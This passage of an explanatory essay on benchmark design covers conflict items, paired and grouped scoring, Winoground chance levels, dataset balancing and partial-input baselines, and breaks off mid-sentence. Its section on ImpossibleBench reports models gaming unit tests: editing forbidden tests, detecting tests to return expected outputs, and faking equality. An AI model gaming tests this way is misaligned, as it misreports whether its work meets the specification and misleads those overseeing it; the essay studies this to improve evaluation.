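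Testing the animal on A and E can't show whether it has learned the order. Choosing A always earned a reward in training and choosing E never did, so an animal that just prefers what has been rewarded will pick A. Any new pair that includes A or E has the same problem. B and D make a better test because each was the right choice in one of its two training pairs, so an animal that goes by past rewards has no reason to prefer either. The series needs at least five pictures because, with four, the two middle ones are neighbours, and the animal has already seen that pair in training.

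Yet a simple associative account can also explain success on the improved test. Suppose each picture gains some of the value of the pictures shown next to it. B appeared with A and C, and D appeared with C and E. The influence of C is the same for both, but A is worth more than E, so B ends up worth more than D and the animal picks B, as it would if it had inferred the order.

The experimenter could respond by rewarding the animal for choosing D on many extra trials, until D is worth more than B. The associative account then predicts that the animal will choose D, while inference predicts that it will choose B. Nobody could have designed this test before someone thought of the rub-off account. Conflict items separate only the hypotheses their designer had in mind, so passing them does not exclude a rival that nobody has proposed yet.

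### Training data that fits two rules

HANS tests models whose training data mostly supported a shortcut. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked in *Learning Which Features Matter* what a model learns when its training data supports two rules equally. Their dataset, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), has 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features.

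In one task, the linguistic feature is that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is that the sentence contains "the". Every training sentence has both features or neither, so a model can classify the training data perfectly by learning either rule. For example, "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" has both. The test sentences have exactly one of the two features. "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb ending in "-ing" but no "the".

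The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the answers the linguistic rule gives on the test sentences. It is +1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither. When both classes are equally common among the sentences and among the model's answers, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so the imaginary model with 70% accuracy on conflict items would get +0.4.

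Warstadt and colleagues used two controls. First, for each feature they included a task in which only that feature predicts the class. They left any model that failed the relevant tasks out of the main comparison, because favoring one feature over another is weak evidence of a preference if the model can detect only one of them. Second, they wrote the test sentences from new templates and included some on which both rules agree. If a model gets those wrong, the cause is the unfamiliar sentences, whichever rule it learned.

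The researchers pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Even the models with little pretraining could detect the linguistic features, but they had a strong bias towards the surface rules. Only the public version followed the linguistic rules with some regularity. The researchers also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones that contradict the surface rule, and models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these to switch to the linguistic rule. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the researchers tried smaller models on the smaller pretraining sets. It still helps show whether a model scores low on conflict items because it lacks a concept or because it has the concept but follows a surface rule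 instead.

Linguists call such a preference among rules that fit the data equally well an *inductive bias*. The BabyLM Challenge measured inductive bias, among other things (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). Entrants could train on at most 100 million words of text, and the RoBERTa models trained on that much still tended to follow surface rules.

### Familiar puzzles with the difficulty removed

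Most well-known puzzles appear in the training data of large language models, along with their solutions. To test whether a model solves a puzzle or recalls the solution, researchers can change the puzzle so that the well-known solution no longer applies. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 puzzles to make each one trivial, and called the results Unpuzzles.

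One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The problem is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes a clever argument about remainders. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. Recalling the answer to the original puzzle gives "no", but the correct answer is now "yes".

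Every model did worse on the altered puzzles even though they are much easier than the originals, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the drop in scores. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the altered puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a control version that keeps the logic of the altered puzzle but changes the story, for example by replacing the chameleons with fans of three football clubs. If a model fails because the wording triggers a memory of the original puzzle, it should do better on the retold version. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the nine models.

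| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better on the retold version, which supports the memory explanation, but how much of the loss it explains varies a lot between models. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the puzzle changed and regained 19 when the story changed too. The o1 model lost 27 and regained only 9. It may have recognized the old puzzle under the new story, or it may be bad at these easy questions for some other reason. With only 64 items, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

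o3 shows no drop from original to altered puzzles on the 64 used here, but drops 13 points on the full set of 97. The two experiments cannot have scored the same answers in the same way, because o3 would then have solved 85 of the 97 originals (87.6%) and 47 of the 64 (73%), leaving 38 correct answers among the other 33 puzzles. It is therefore unclear whether o3 had the problem at all, and its successors may not have it.

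The solutions provide more direct evidence. Human annotators found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to altered puzzles. In 22 of these, o1 reproduced the old solution almost exactly and got the wrong answer. Random slips would not produce these near-copies. In six others, the final answer was right. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the old argument about remainders, found that it no longer rules anything out, and answered "yes" without mentioning that purple and yellow can pair up. A model can therefore answer a yes-or-no conflict item correctly without using the intended solution.

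### A stated rule against a memorized one

A test item can also create a conflict by stating a new rule that contradicts a familiar one. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such items to test two small Qwen2.5 models that they had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems from MATH so that each contains a false rule and an instruction to use it. In one problem, the rule is to find the number of divisors of 12 = 2² × 3 by adding 2 + 1 and 1 + 1, which gives 5. The model instead multiplied the two sums, which is the correct method in ordinary mathematics, and answered 6.

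The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so ambiguous or unsolvable problems account for only a small part of the drop.

The model solved about four in ten of the rewritten problems, each of which required applying the new rule. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the result as definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows and doesn't reason. They give three examples of errors that follow the old rule but don't count such errors, so some of the others may be plain miscalculations. The audit did not check whether Gemini's reference answers are correct. Chen and colleagues also don't report how the models did on these problems before the reinforcement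 learning, which may have strengthened the habit of following the old rule, weakened it or left it unchanged.

*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, gives the model some worked examples, and separately measures how often the model still uses standard arithmetic. The less capable models did so often, even after many examples. The scores of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, varied mainly with its ability to put its answer in the required format. Without the separate measurement, this variation could have been mistaken for changes in reasoning.

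The memorization score in *Logic-RL* (2025) also lacks such a count. It is high when a model solves the puzzles it trained on but fails on slightly altered ones. The score doesn't depend on which wrong answers the model gives, so a recalled solution and an arithmetic slip affect it equally.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In programming benchmarks, a model usually receives a written specification and a set of unit tests, short programs that check what its code does. The benchmark counts a task as solved if the tests pass. As long as the tests are right, a model that follows the specification gets the same credit as one that does whatever makes the tests pass.

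In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 deliberately make the tests wrong for 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench that involve repairing real software. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value changes. For example, one function should count certain integers between 10 and 20, and the altered test expects 3 instead of the correct count, 2. In the "conflicting" version, a second test contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both.

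A model that follows the specification now has a pass rate of 0%, so any pass means that the model violated the specification. This distinguishes the shortcut from the intended solution more clearly than expected pass rates of 95% and 5% would. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also ran the altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unchanged code, and discarded any task where either one passed.

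GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (three) of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detects the test and returns the required output, or that counts the test's calls and changes its answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created a value that compares as equal to any text.

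Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that are easier in the original benchmark, so the cheating does not come from an inability to do the task properly. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell to nearly zero, so the passes had depended on seeing them. The models are all from 2025, and the rates for their successors may be quite different. The pass rate also counts only successful attempts, so it does not distinguish a model that tried to game the tests and failed from one that followed the specification.

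### Is it a shortcut, or did the model just not cope?

These scores could be accurate and still not reveal shortcuts. Conflict items are deliberately unusual. People don't normally write puzzles with the difficulty removed, so a model may fail because its training data included nothing similar or because it misinterprets the question.

A subject can fail a test item for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early studies that concluded dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs then searched badly, but later work found that the moving container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that they have the ability. Language models have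 a similar problem with sums of large numbers. They receive text in chunks of several characters, which makes the digits hard to line up, and their arithmetic improves a lot when researchers reduce this obstacle.

A control condition with the same oddity but no conflict answers the sceptic. The MSGS test sentences on which the shortcut and the intended solution agree are such a control, and the retold puzzles come close. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) builds the control into the items. Its models learn from text games in which each obstacle has a usual tool, such as a key for a chest. In some games the key will never work and the player has to use another tool, such as a hammer. That other tool is always the usual one for a different obstacle, so unfamiliarity with the hammer can't explain why a model sticks with the key.

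With the same design, we can also calculate when sticking with the key is a mistake. In a normal game, the key fails 20% of the time by chance. If, say, 5% of games are changed, the probability that the model is in a changed game is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%, after one failure, 57% after two, and 87% after three. Trying the key a second time is therefore sensible, but a fourth try suggests that the model is following a habit.

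Unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy, and researchers can measure this effect separately by removing a problem's familiar meanings without introducing misleading associations. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, still reach 20% to 30% accuracy when the wording completely disguises what a problem is about. A model that only looked up memorized associations should do worse. But these scores also mean that much of any failure on unfamiliar items may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

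Misreading is harder to rule out. A person who sees the chameleon puzzle with 15 instead of 13 might take it for a misprint and answer the puzzle they know. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports a similar case. In its variant of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there are never more than two rabbits. A reasoning model considered this reading, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile, and calculated the usual sequence. Whether this was a failure of reasoning or a bad guess about what the questioner meant depends on what the model would have done if told that the condition was deliberate.

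Zhong and colleagues ran nearly that experiment. In their loosest prompt, they told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so a model that chose the tests was obeying half of its instructions. In their strictest, they told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, so most of its apparent cheating there came from how it resolved an unclear request. o3 still passed 33% under the strictest prompt, so unclear instructions explain less of its behaviour.

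On SWE-bench, the prompt's wording mattered less. GPT-5 passed 66% of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. Letting the models end a task by flagging it for a human reduced GPT-5's pass rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So GPT-5 could often detect that something was wrong with the task, and it gamed the tests mainly when it was repeatedly prompted to try again.

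## Balancing items and scores so that naive strategies gain nothing

A conflict item exposes one suspected shortcut. Designers can also guard against a whole family of naive strategies by grouping items and giving credit only when a system gets every item in a group right.

### Pairs that need opposite answers

A benchmark can ask "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about two pictures, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. A system that ignores the pictures and follows a fixed rule gives the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one right. Across such pairs, its item accuracy is 50%, and its *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which both answers are right, is 0%.

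A system could also ignore the pictures and answer at random, saying "yes" with probability *q* each time. It is then right about the first picture with probability *q* and about the second with probability 1 − *q*:

$$\text{item accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{pair accuracy} = q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The product is largest at *q* = ½, where it equals ¼. Choosing a different *q* for each question doesn't help, because no question can contribute more than ¼ to the average. So a system that answers each item separately without the picture has an expected pair accuracy of at most 25%, even if it has learned exactly which answers usually go with which questions. The limit also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, because the probabilities of giving the two right answers add up to at most 1, so their product is at most ¼.

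Pairs also help to interpret a middling score. Suppose a model gets 80% of the items right. It might solve 60% of the pairs and give one fixed answer to every item in the rest, for a pair accuracy of 60%. Or it might try to solve every item and answer 20% of them wrongly at random, for a pair accuracy of 64%. A small test can't distinguish 60% from 64%, so it is also worth reporting the share of pairs with two wrong answers, which is zero in the first case and 4% in the second.

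*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced VQA v2, the best-known paired dataset, which revises an earlier collection of questions about pictures. For each question and picture in the original collection, VQA v2 adds a second picture for which the same question has a different answer, as Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) explain in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. For example, "Who is wearing glasses?" comes with two pictures that need different answers. In a dataset of only such pairs, a system that reads just the questions can get at most half of the items right.

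This protects only against strategies that ignore the pictures. If most of the dogs with collars were photographed indoors and most of those without were photographed outdoors, a system could get both items right by looking for the sky.

### Twin sentences and contrast sets

The twin sentences of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the two about the trophy and the suitcase, apply the same idea to text by changing one word to reverse the answer. Pairing makes clues in the shared text useless, but the changed word can itself be a clue, as "exciting" and "dull" were in the WinoGrande pair about the monkey. A system that uses such a clue gets full credit for the pair.

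A *contrast set* adds such partners to an existing test. Researchers make small edits to its items, often changing the right answer, and check whether a model gets both the original and edited versions right. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating. If "forks" is replaced with "meatballs", they describe the spaghetti. A parser that attaches every "with" phrase to the verb gets only the first sentence right. Around 2020, researchers made contrast sets for several older datasets, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a paragraph) and a collection of IMDb film reviews.

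*EvOrderBench* (2026) uses groups of four items that share one question about the order of two actions in a recorded episode but show different selections of frames. The right answer is an order only if the frames show that both actions happened and that one ended before the other began. Otherwise it is "unclear", even when one order is more plausible because, say, one object ends up on top of the other. A model that always names the more plausible order, or always answers "unclear", fails any group where the right answer is an order for some items and "unclear" for others.

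### Winoground's chance level of one in six

*Winoground* (2022) pairs both sides of the problem. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, in the manner of "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". The model gives each combination of a caption *C* and a picture *I* a score *s*(*C*, *I*) for how well they fit. There are three ways to grade an item:

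- The *text score* is 1 if each picture gets a higher score with its own caption than with the other caption.
- The *image score* is 1 if each caption gets a higher score with its own picture than with the other picture.
- The *group score* is 1 if both of these are 1.

(Some later work, including *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), swaps the names of the text score and the image score, so it is worth checking which is meant.)

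Suppose the four fit scores are random numbers. The text score depends on two comparisons that have no number in common, so its chance level is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the same is true of the image score. The group score requires both correct combinations to rank above both incorrect ones. Six pairs of combinations are equally likely to take the top two places, and only one is the correct pair, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. Multiplying the chance levels of the text and image scores would wrongly give 1/16, because both scores use the same four numbers.

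That figure applies to a model that produces four fit scores. A chatbot that answers the four comparisons as separate questions, guessing at random each time, would get all of them right only 1/16 of the time. Researchers need to know which method a system used before they can say it scored below chance.

Naive strategies do worse than either. A system that ignores the pictures gives each caption the same score with both pictures, and one that ignores word order can't distinguish the two captions. Both systems produce ties, which get no points.

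Some well-known models have scored below one in six. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) gives a group score of 8.75% for CLIP and 10.75% for SigLIP 2, which both compare pictures and texts as vectors. They beat chance at choosing a caption for a picture (31.25% and 37.25%) but scored well below chance at choosing a picture for a caption (11% and 13.25%).

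Some failures on Winoground have causes other than misunderstanding word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning about the picture and text, and 12.5% contain unusual or nearly ungrammatical text. It also reports that FLAVA, an older model, has a group score of 9.00 or 14.25 depending on how its fit scores are computed.

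### Whether strict group scores understate ability

In an invented example, a model gives the first picture a fit score of 0.32 with its own caption and 0.30 with the other. It gives the second picture 0.26 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other. Each picture scores higher with its own caption, so the text score is 1. But the second caption scores higher with the first picture (0.30) than with its own (0.26), so the image score and the group score are 0. The model scores the first picture higher with either caption, and this outweighs the small, correct effect of matching picture to caption.

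Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that the group score therefore underestimates models. They propose to compare the two ways of assigning the captions to the pictures and to give credit if the correct assignment has the higher total. In the example, it wins by 0.58 to 0.55. The reason this works is easy to see if we write each fit score as a general preference for the picture, *a*, plus one for the caption, *b*, plus a part *m* that depends on the combination:

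$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j + m_{ij}, \qquad (s_{11}+s_{22}) - (s_{12}+s_{21}) = m_{11}+m_{22}-m_{12}-m_{21}$$

The matching score cancels out general preferences. It also raises the chance of passing at random, since two pictures and two captions allow only two assignments. For *k* pictures and *k* captions, Zhu, Zhang and Tang prove that a model with random fit scores passes the group score with probability (*k* − 1)!/(2*k* − 1)! and the matching score with probability 1/*k*!. These probabilities are 1/6 and 1/2 for two of each, and 1/60 and 1/6 for three of each.

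The table gives their Winoground results in per cent. The last two columns correct for the different chance levels by showing how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score each model covers.

| Model | Group score | Matching score | Group, corrected | Matching, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | −11 | 20 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | −8 | 34 |
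| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | 64 | 83 |

Much, but not all, of SigLIP's rise from 10 to 67 comes from the higher chance level. With 400 items, random guessing would almost never score 67% where chance is 50%, so the model has some ability to match captions to pictures that the group score did not show.

It may not deserve credit for that information, because the matching score relies on a feature of the benchmark's design: each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures. A model asked whether one caption fits one picture has no such information. The same kind of knowledge would also undermine yes-or-no pairs. A system that knew that exactly one picture in each pair needs a "yes" could toss a coin for the first and give the opposite answer for the second, which raises its expected pair accuracy from at most 25% to 50%. The guarantee for pairs holds only if the system answers each item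 separately.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang reply that a model can turn a matching score into an ordinary group score by fine-tuning on the assignments it chose, without seeing the right answers. They therefore describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above the estimated human score of 85.5%. That comparison seems unfair to the humans, who would presumably do better if they could also use the one-to-one rule.

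They also tried a version without the groups, in which SigLIP-B16 had to match all of the pictures with all of the captions at once. It scored 44.38%, far above its group score. But a system that recognized the subject of every picture and guessed at random between the two captions about that subject would be right about half of the time, so the ungrouped result isn't evidence that SigLIP understands word order. Reporting both the group score and the matching score, each next to its own chance level, is clearest. The group score measures judgments that a model can make on separate inputs, and the matching score can detect weak sensitivity that general preferences might hide.

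### Items that contain rival explanations

Benchmark designers can use pairs and groups to compare a model's answers across items. They can also balance the evidence within one item, so that several explanations look equally good until the solver checks whether the clues fit together.

Suppose someone opened a safe in a house and stole a necklace. The safe needs its key, which passed between three suspects. Ana had the key on Monday, Ben on Tuesday and Cleo on Wednesday. Each suspect visited the house on one day. The item comes in three versions, which differ only in the days of the visits:

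| Suspect | Had the key | Visit, version 1 | Visit, version 2 | Visit, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday | Monday | Wednesday | Tuesday |
| Ben | Tuesday | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday |
| Cleo | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday | Wednesday |

The thief must have had the key on the day of the visit, so it is Ana in version 1, Ben in version 2 and Cleo in version 3. Choosing the suspect with the most mentions fails because the text names everyone twice, and choosing the one with the most clues fails because each suspect has two incriminating facts, possession of the key and a visit. Each day also occurs twice. A system that breaks these ties by always choosing the last suspect gets only one version right. One that guesses at random gets all three right once in 27 tries on average.

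The three versions still contain an artifact. Ana visits on Tuesday only when Cleo is the thief, so a system trained on such items could learn "Ana on Tuesday means Cleo" and ignore everything else. To remove this clue, the designer also has to vary who had the key on which day. There are six ways to assign the three key days and three possible thieves for each, which makes 18 versions. Across all 18, each individual statement appears equally often with each thief.

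A model can still find the thief without understanding keys or safes, by picking the name paired with the same day twice. A conflict item can test for this shortcut by having the thief carry off a locked box and open it with the key the next day. With the days of version 3, the answer is now Ben, who visited on Monday and had the key on Tuesday, but the shortcut still gives Cleo.

In this example the model chooses from a list of explanations. When it writes its own, the scoring must deal with explanations that merely repeat the evidence. Sun and Saparov (2025) address this in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, which tests *inductive* reasoning (inferring a general rule from cases) and *abductive* reasoning (inferring a fact that would explain what one observes). A program generates a small world of invented categories and hides some of its facts. The model is given observations that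 follow from the hidden facts and has to propose what those facts are.

If Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and all three are cute, the intended explanation is "All cats are cute". But a model could also answer "Amy is cute, Sally is cute, Polly is cute". Sun and Saparov count this as valid, since each observation follows trivially from itself, so it passes their *weak accuracy*, which requires only that the answer explain every observation. It fails *strong accuracy*, which requires the intended explanation. A third measure, *quality*, grades the answers in between. Write *n*(*h*) for the number of times that a proposed fact *h* serves as a premise in the proofs of the observations, *H* for the set of proposed facts and *H*\* for the intended set. For a valid answer,

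$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{average of } n(h) \text{ over } H}{\text{average of } n(h) \text{ over } H^*}$$

and an answer that fails to explain everything gets 0. "All cats are cute" explains three observations, so the average for the intended set is 3. Each restated observation explains only itself, so the average for the copied answer is 1 and its quality is 1/3. In a larger example from the paper, the intended set has three facts that each serve three times. An answer with five facts, which splits "All rodents are mammals" into separate claims about rats and squirrels and adds a needless one about cats, has an average of 2 and a quality of 0.67.

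Copying would therefore earn perfect weak accuracy but only about a third of the quality points. The models' weak accuracy fell steeply in more complex worlds, so they were not simply copying. But Sun and Saparov list restating observations among the common errors, along with reversing rules, as in "All mammals are cats". Even GPT-5.4 and o3, whose weak accuracy was often close to perfect in simple worlds, had clearly lower strong accuracy, a gap that a benchmark reporting only weak accuracy would have hidden.

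### The dispute over balancing

The 18 versions of the theft meet a standard that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed for language tests in general. In *Competency Problems*, they argue that no single feature of an item should carry any information about its label. With |*Y*| equally common labels, this means that for every feature *x_i*,

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

The standard applies even to correlations that hold outside the dataset. In real film reviews, "amazing" usually appears in praise, so a company that wants to sort reviews has good reason to use the word. But a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and does not judge by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues say that in a test of understanding, even this genuine correlation lets a system answer without understanding the review.

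They also explain why people rarely produce such data. Suppose a writer who thinks of a negative item containing "amazing" discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. Positive items then make up 1/(2 − *r*) of the finished items with that word, instead of one half. This share is 56% when *r* = 0.2 and 67% when *r* = 0.5. Collecting more items from the same writers makes the bias easier for both models and researchers to detect, but does not bring the share back to one half.

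To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test. If a word occurs *n* times, goes with a label in a share *p̂* of those cases, and would do so in a share *p*₀ without bias, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

SNLI has three labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. With 28,000 words tested, a strict correction for the number of tests raises the threshold for *z* to about 5. With the counts that Poliak and colleagues reported for "nobody" (52 occurrences, all in contradictions), *z* is about 10. A word that occurred 40,000 times, with just 36% of those occurrences in neutral examples, would have a *z* of about 11. The test therefore flags common words that a list of the most lopsided words would miss. In SNLI, the two words with the highest *z* for neutral were "for" and "to".

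A bias with a high *z* is unlikely to be chance, but it may still be small. Knowing that a word goes with neutral 36% of the time, for example, barely improves a guess. Gardner and colleagues therefore tested whether models respond to such words by giving a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input. For the 50 words with the highest *z* for a label, the model gave that label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, than for the 50 with the lowest. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the words may matter less in whole sentences.

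Their analysis also suggests that the edits used to make contrast sets should change the label half of the time. The edited items are then unbiased under strong assumptions, which they don't expect real data to meet. The edits to BoolQ changed the label a median of 43% of the time across words, and almost no word in the edited questions was detectably biased. Every edit to the IMDb reviews changed the label, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals.

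This result concerns the edited items on their own, so it does not count against tests that include both versions of each matched pair. Because the two versions always have different answers, every word the editor leaves alone occurs once with each label. The words the editor replaces can stay biased, because turning praise into criticism usually means swapping a word like "amazing" for one like "awful".

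Schwartz and Stanovsky think this kind of balancing is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a training set has four items: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. Yet a system can memorize the four phrases and learn nothing about negation. It will then call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the designer would have to balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. But once every combination is balanced up to the length of the longest text, nothing in a text predicts its label, so a system has nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and still leave something to learn.

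Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want to reach that point. Most of what people communicate goes unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions. For example, they assume that a person who receives a gift is happy, and that a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too large. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a model that had never learned them would understand less. They would rather train models to notice when the context is insufficient and to abstain or ask. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalize.

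Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about defaults is strong for training data but weaker for tests. A model doesn't learn from a test set, so making "amazing" uninformative there takes no knowledge away. It only stops a model from earning marks for the default in a test of something else, and another test can measure whether the model knows the default. As for the regress, a test designer doesn't need to balance every combination. In the theft items, no single statement is informative, but a suspect's key day and visit day together are, because the items test the ability to compare them. The designer has to decide which combinations belong to the intended solution and balance the others. They are right that nobody can be sure of having found all the others, as the trick with the repeated day shows.

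### Answer options that refer to other options

*From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) changes the answer format of four-option questions without changing their content. The original options become statements I to IV, exactly one of which is right, and the new options are logical claims about these statements. If II is right, then "only II is right", "I or II is right" and "neither I nor III is right" are all true, and "only IV is right" is false. The model has to select every true claim. A program can generate the new options and their correct answers, so the new item is as sound as the old one.

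Twelve models from 2025 and early 2026 scored 78.5% to 83% on the original exam questions. They scored 52% to 74% on harder questions in the ordinary format and 5% to 38% on recast ones. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 79.5% on recast questions. Their score is only roughly comparable with the models' scores, because the volunteers answered a fixed set of 30 questions, while an adaptive procedure chose up to 60 for each model in each format.

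Liu and colleagues claim that the format makes memorized answers useless. Their proof assumes that a model has no information about how the new options relate to the old ones. But the item contains the four statements, and the relations are ordinary uses of "or", "not" and "only". A model that has memorized the right statement, or found it by a shortcut, can work out everything else.

A system that picks one of the four statements at random and then applies the logic without error will select exactly the right claims a quarter of the time. Five of the twelve models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better than this, scoring 25% or less, although they had done much better than guessing on questions in the ordinary format. Their main difficulty must therefore be the added step, and the failures that Liu and colleagues examined fit this. Of 408 failures, 90% involved errors in turning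 the judgments about the statements into a complete selection, and only 21% involved misunderstanding the original logic (some involved both). Models often stopped after finding one or two true claims. The new format reveals a weakness in giving complete answers, but a low score on it is not evidence that a model used shortcuts on the original questions.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also used an older method that bears more directly on that question. They replaced the correct option with "None of the above", so that a model could no longer recognize the right answer by its wording. Accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points for every model, which suggests that the models were not relying much on the text of the correct option. A test in this format should also include items on which "None of the above" is wrong, because otherwise a system that always chooses it gets a perfect score.

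## What a baseline's success or failure proves

Targeted baselines can find shortcuts that balancing has missed, but it is easy to read too much into their scores, whether low or high.

### Clues that neither half of the input contains

A partial-input baseline may fail because its classifier is too weak, as happened on DPR. A more basic problem, Feng and colleagues point out, is that even a perfect classifier that sees only one part of the input will miss a clue that exists only in the combination of two parts.

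A partial-input baseline can fail even when a dataset contains a shortcut. One altered version of SNLI demonstrates this by including three copies of every item, each with a different label, and replacing each copy's premise with the name of its label. Every hypothesis then appears with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only baseline cannot beat chance, even though the premise gives the answer. A premise-only baseline would expose the shortcut immediately.

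Their other version defeats both baselines. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the two together determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

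Every code word occurs once with each label. Someone who knows only that the premise contains A, or only that the hypothesis contains D, therefore has a one in three chance of guessing the label correctly. A system that sees both code words can get every item right by memorizing nine combinations, without reading the rest of either sentence.

Crowdworkers don't write in code, so Feng and colleagues looked for a natural example in the original SNLI. A classifier based on BERT reached 70.10% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% from the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.28% from both full sentences. In one test item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera. The hypothesis-only classifier got this wrong, but the classifier that also received the word "camera" correctly predicted "contradiction". The training items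 it treated as most similar included two captions about children smiling at a camera, each paired with a contradictory sentence about crying.

The 4.5-point gain means that the classifier given the extra noun solved at least 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun alone looks useless to people. One could object that "camera" is weak but genuine evidence that a child is smiling. Either way, a classifier that sees only one word of the premise cannot be comparing the two sentences as intended, and a hypothesis-only baseline would have classed these items as hard.

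### Removing the interactions from a model's scores

Feng and colleagues had to guess which word to add. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) describe a more general method, which measures how much a trained model gains by combining two parts of its input. They developed it for models that classify a text together with an image, but it would also work for a premise and a hypothesis.

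The method relies on the idea of an *additive* model. For each possible answer, such a model computes one score from the text *t* and another from the image *v* and adds them up, so an image contributes the same amount whatever text comes with it. In an *interactive* model, the image's contribution can depend on the text. For any trained model *f*, Hessel and Lee compute the additive model that comes closest to it. They run *f* on every text combined with every image, including mismatched pairs, and replace the score of each real pair with

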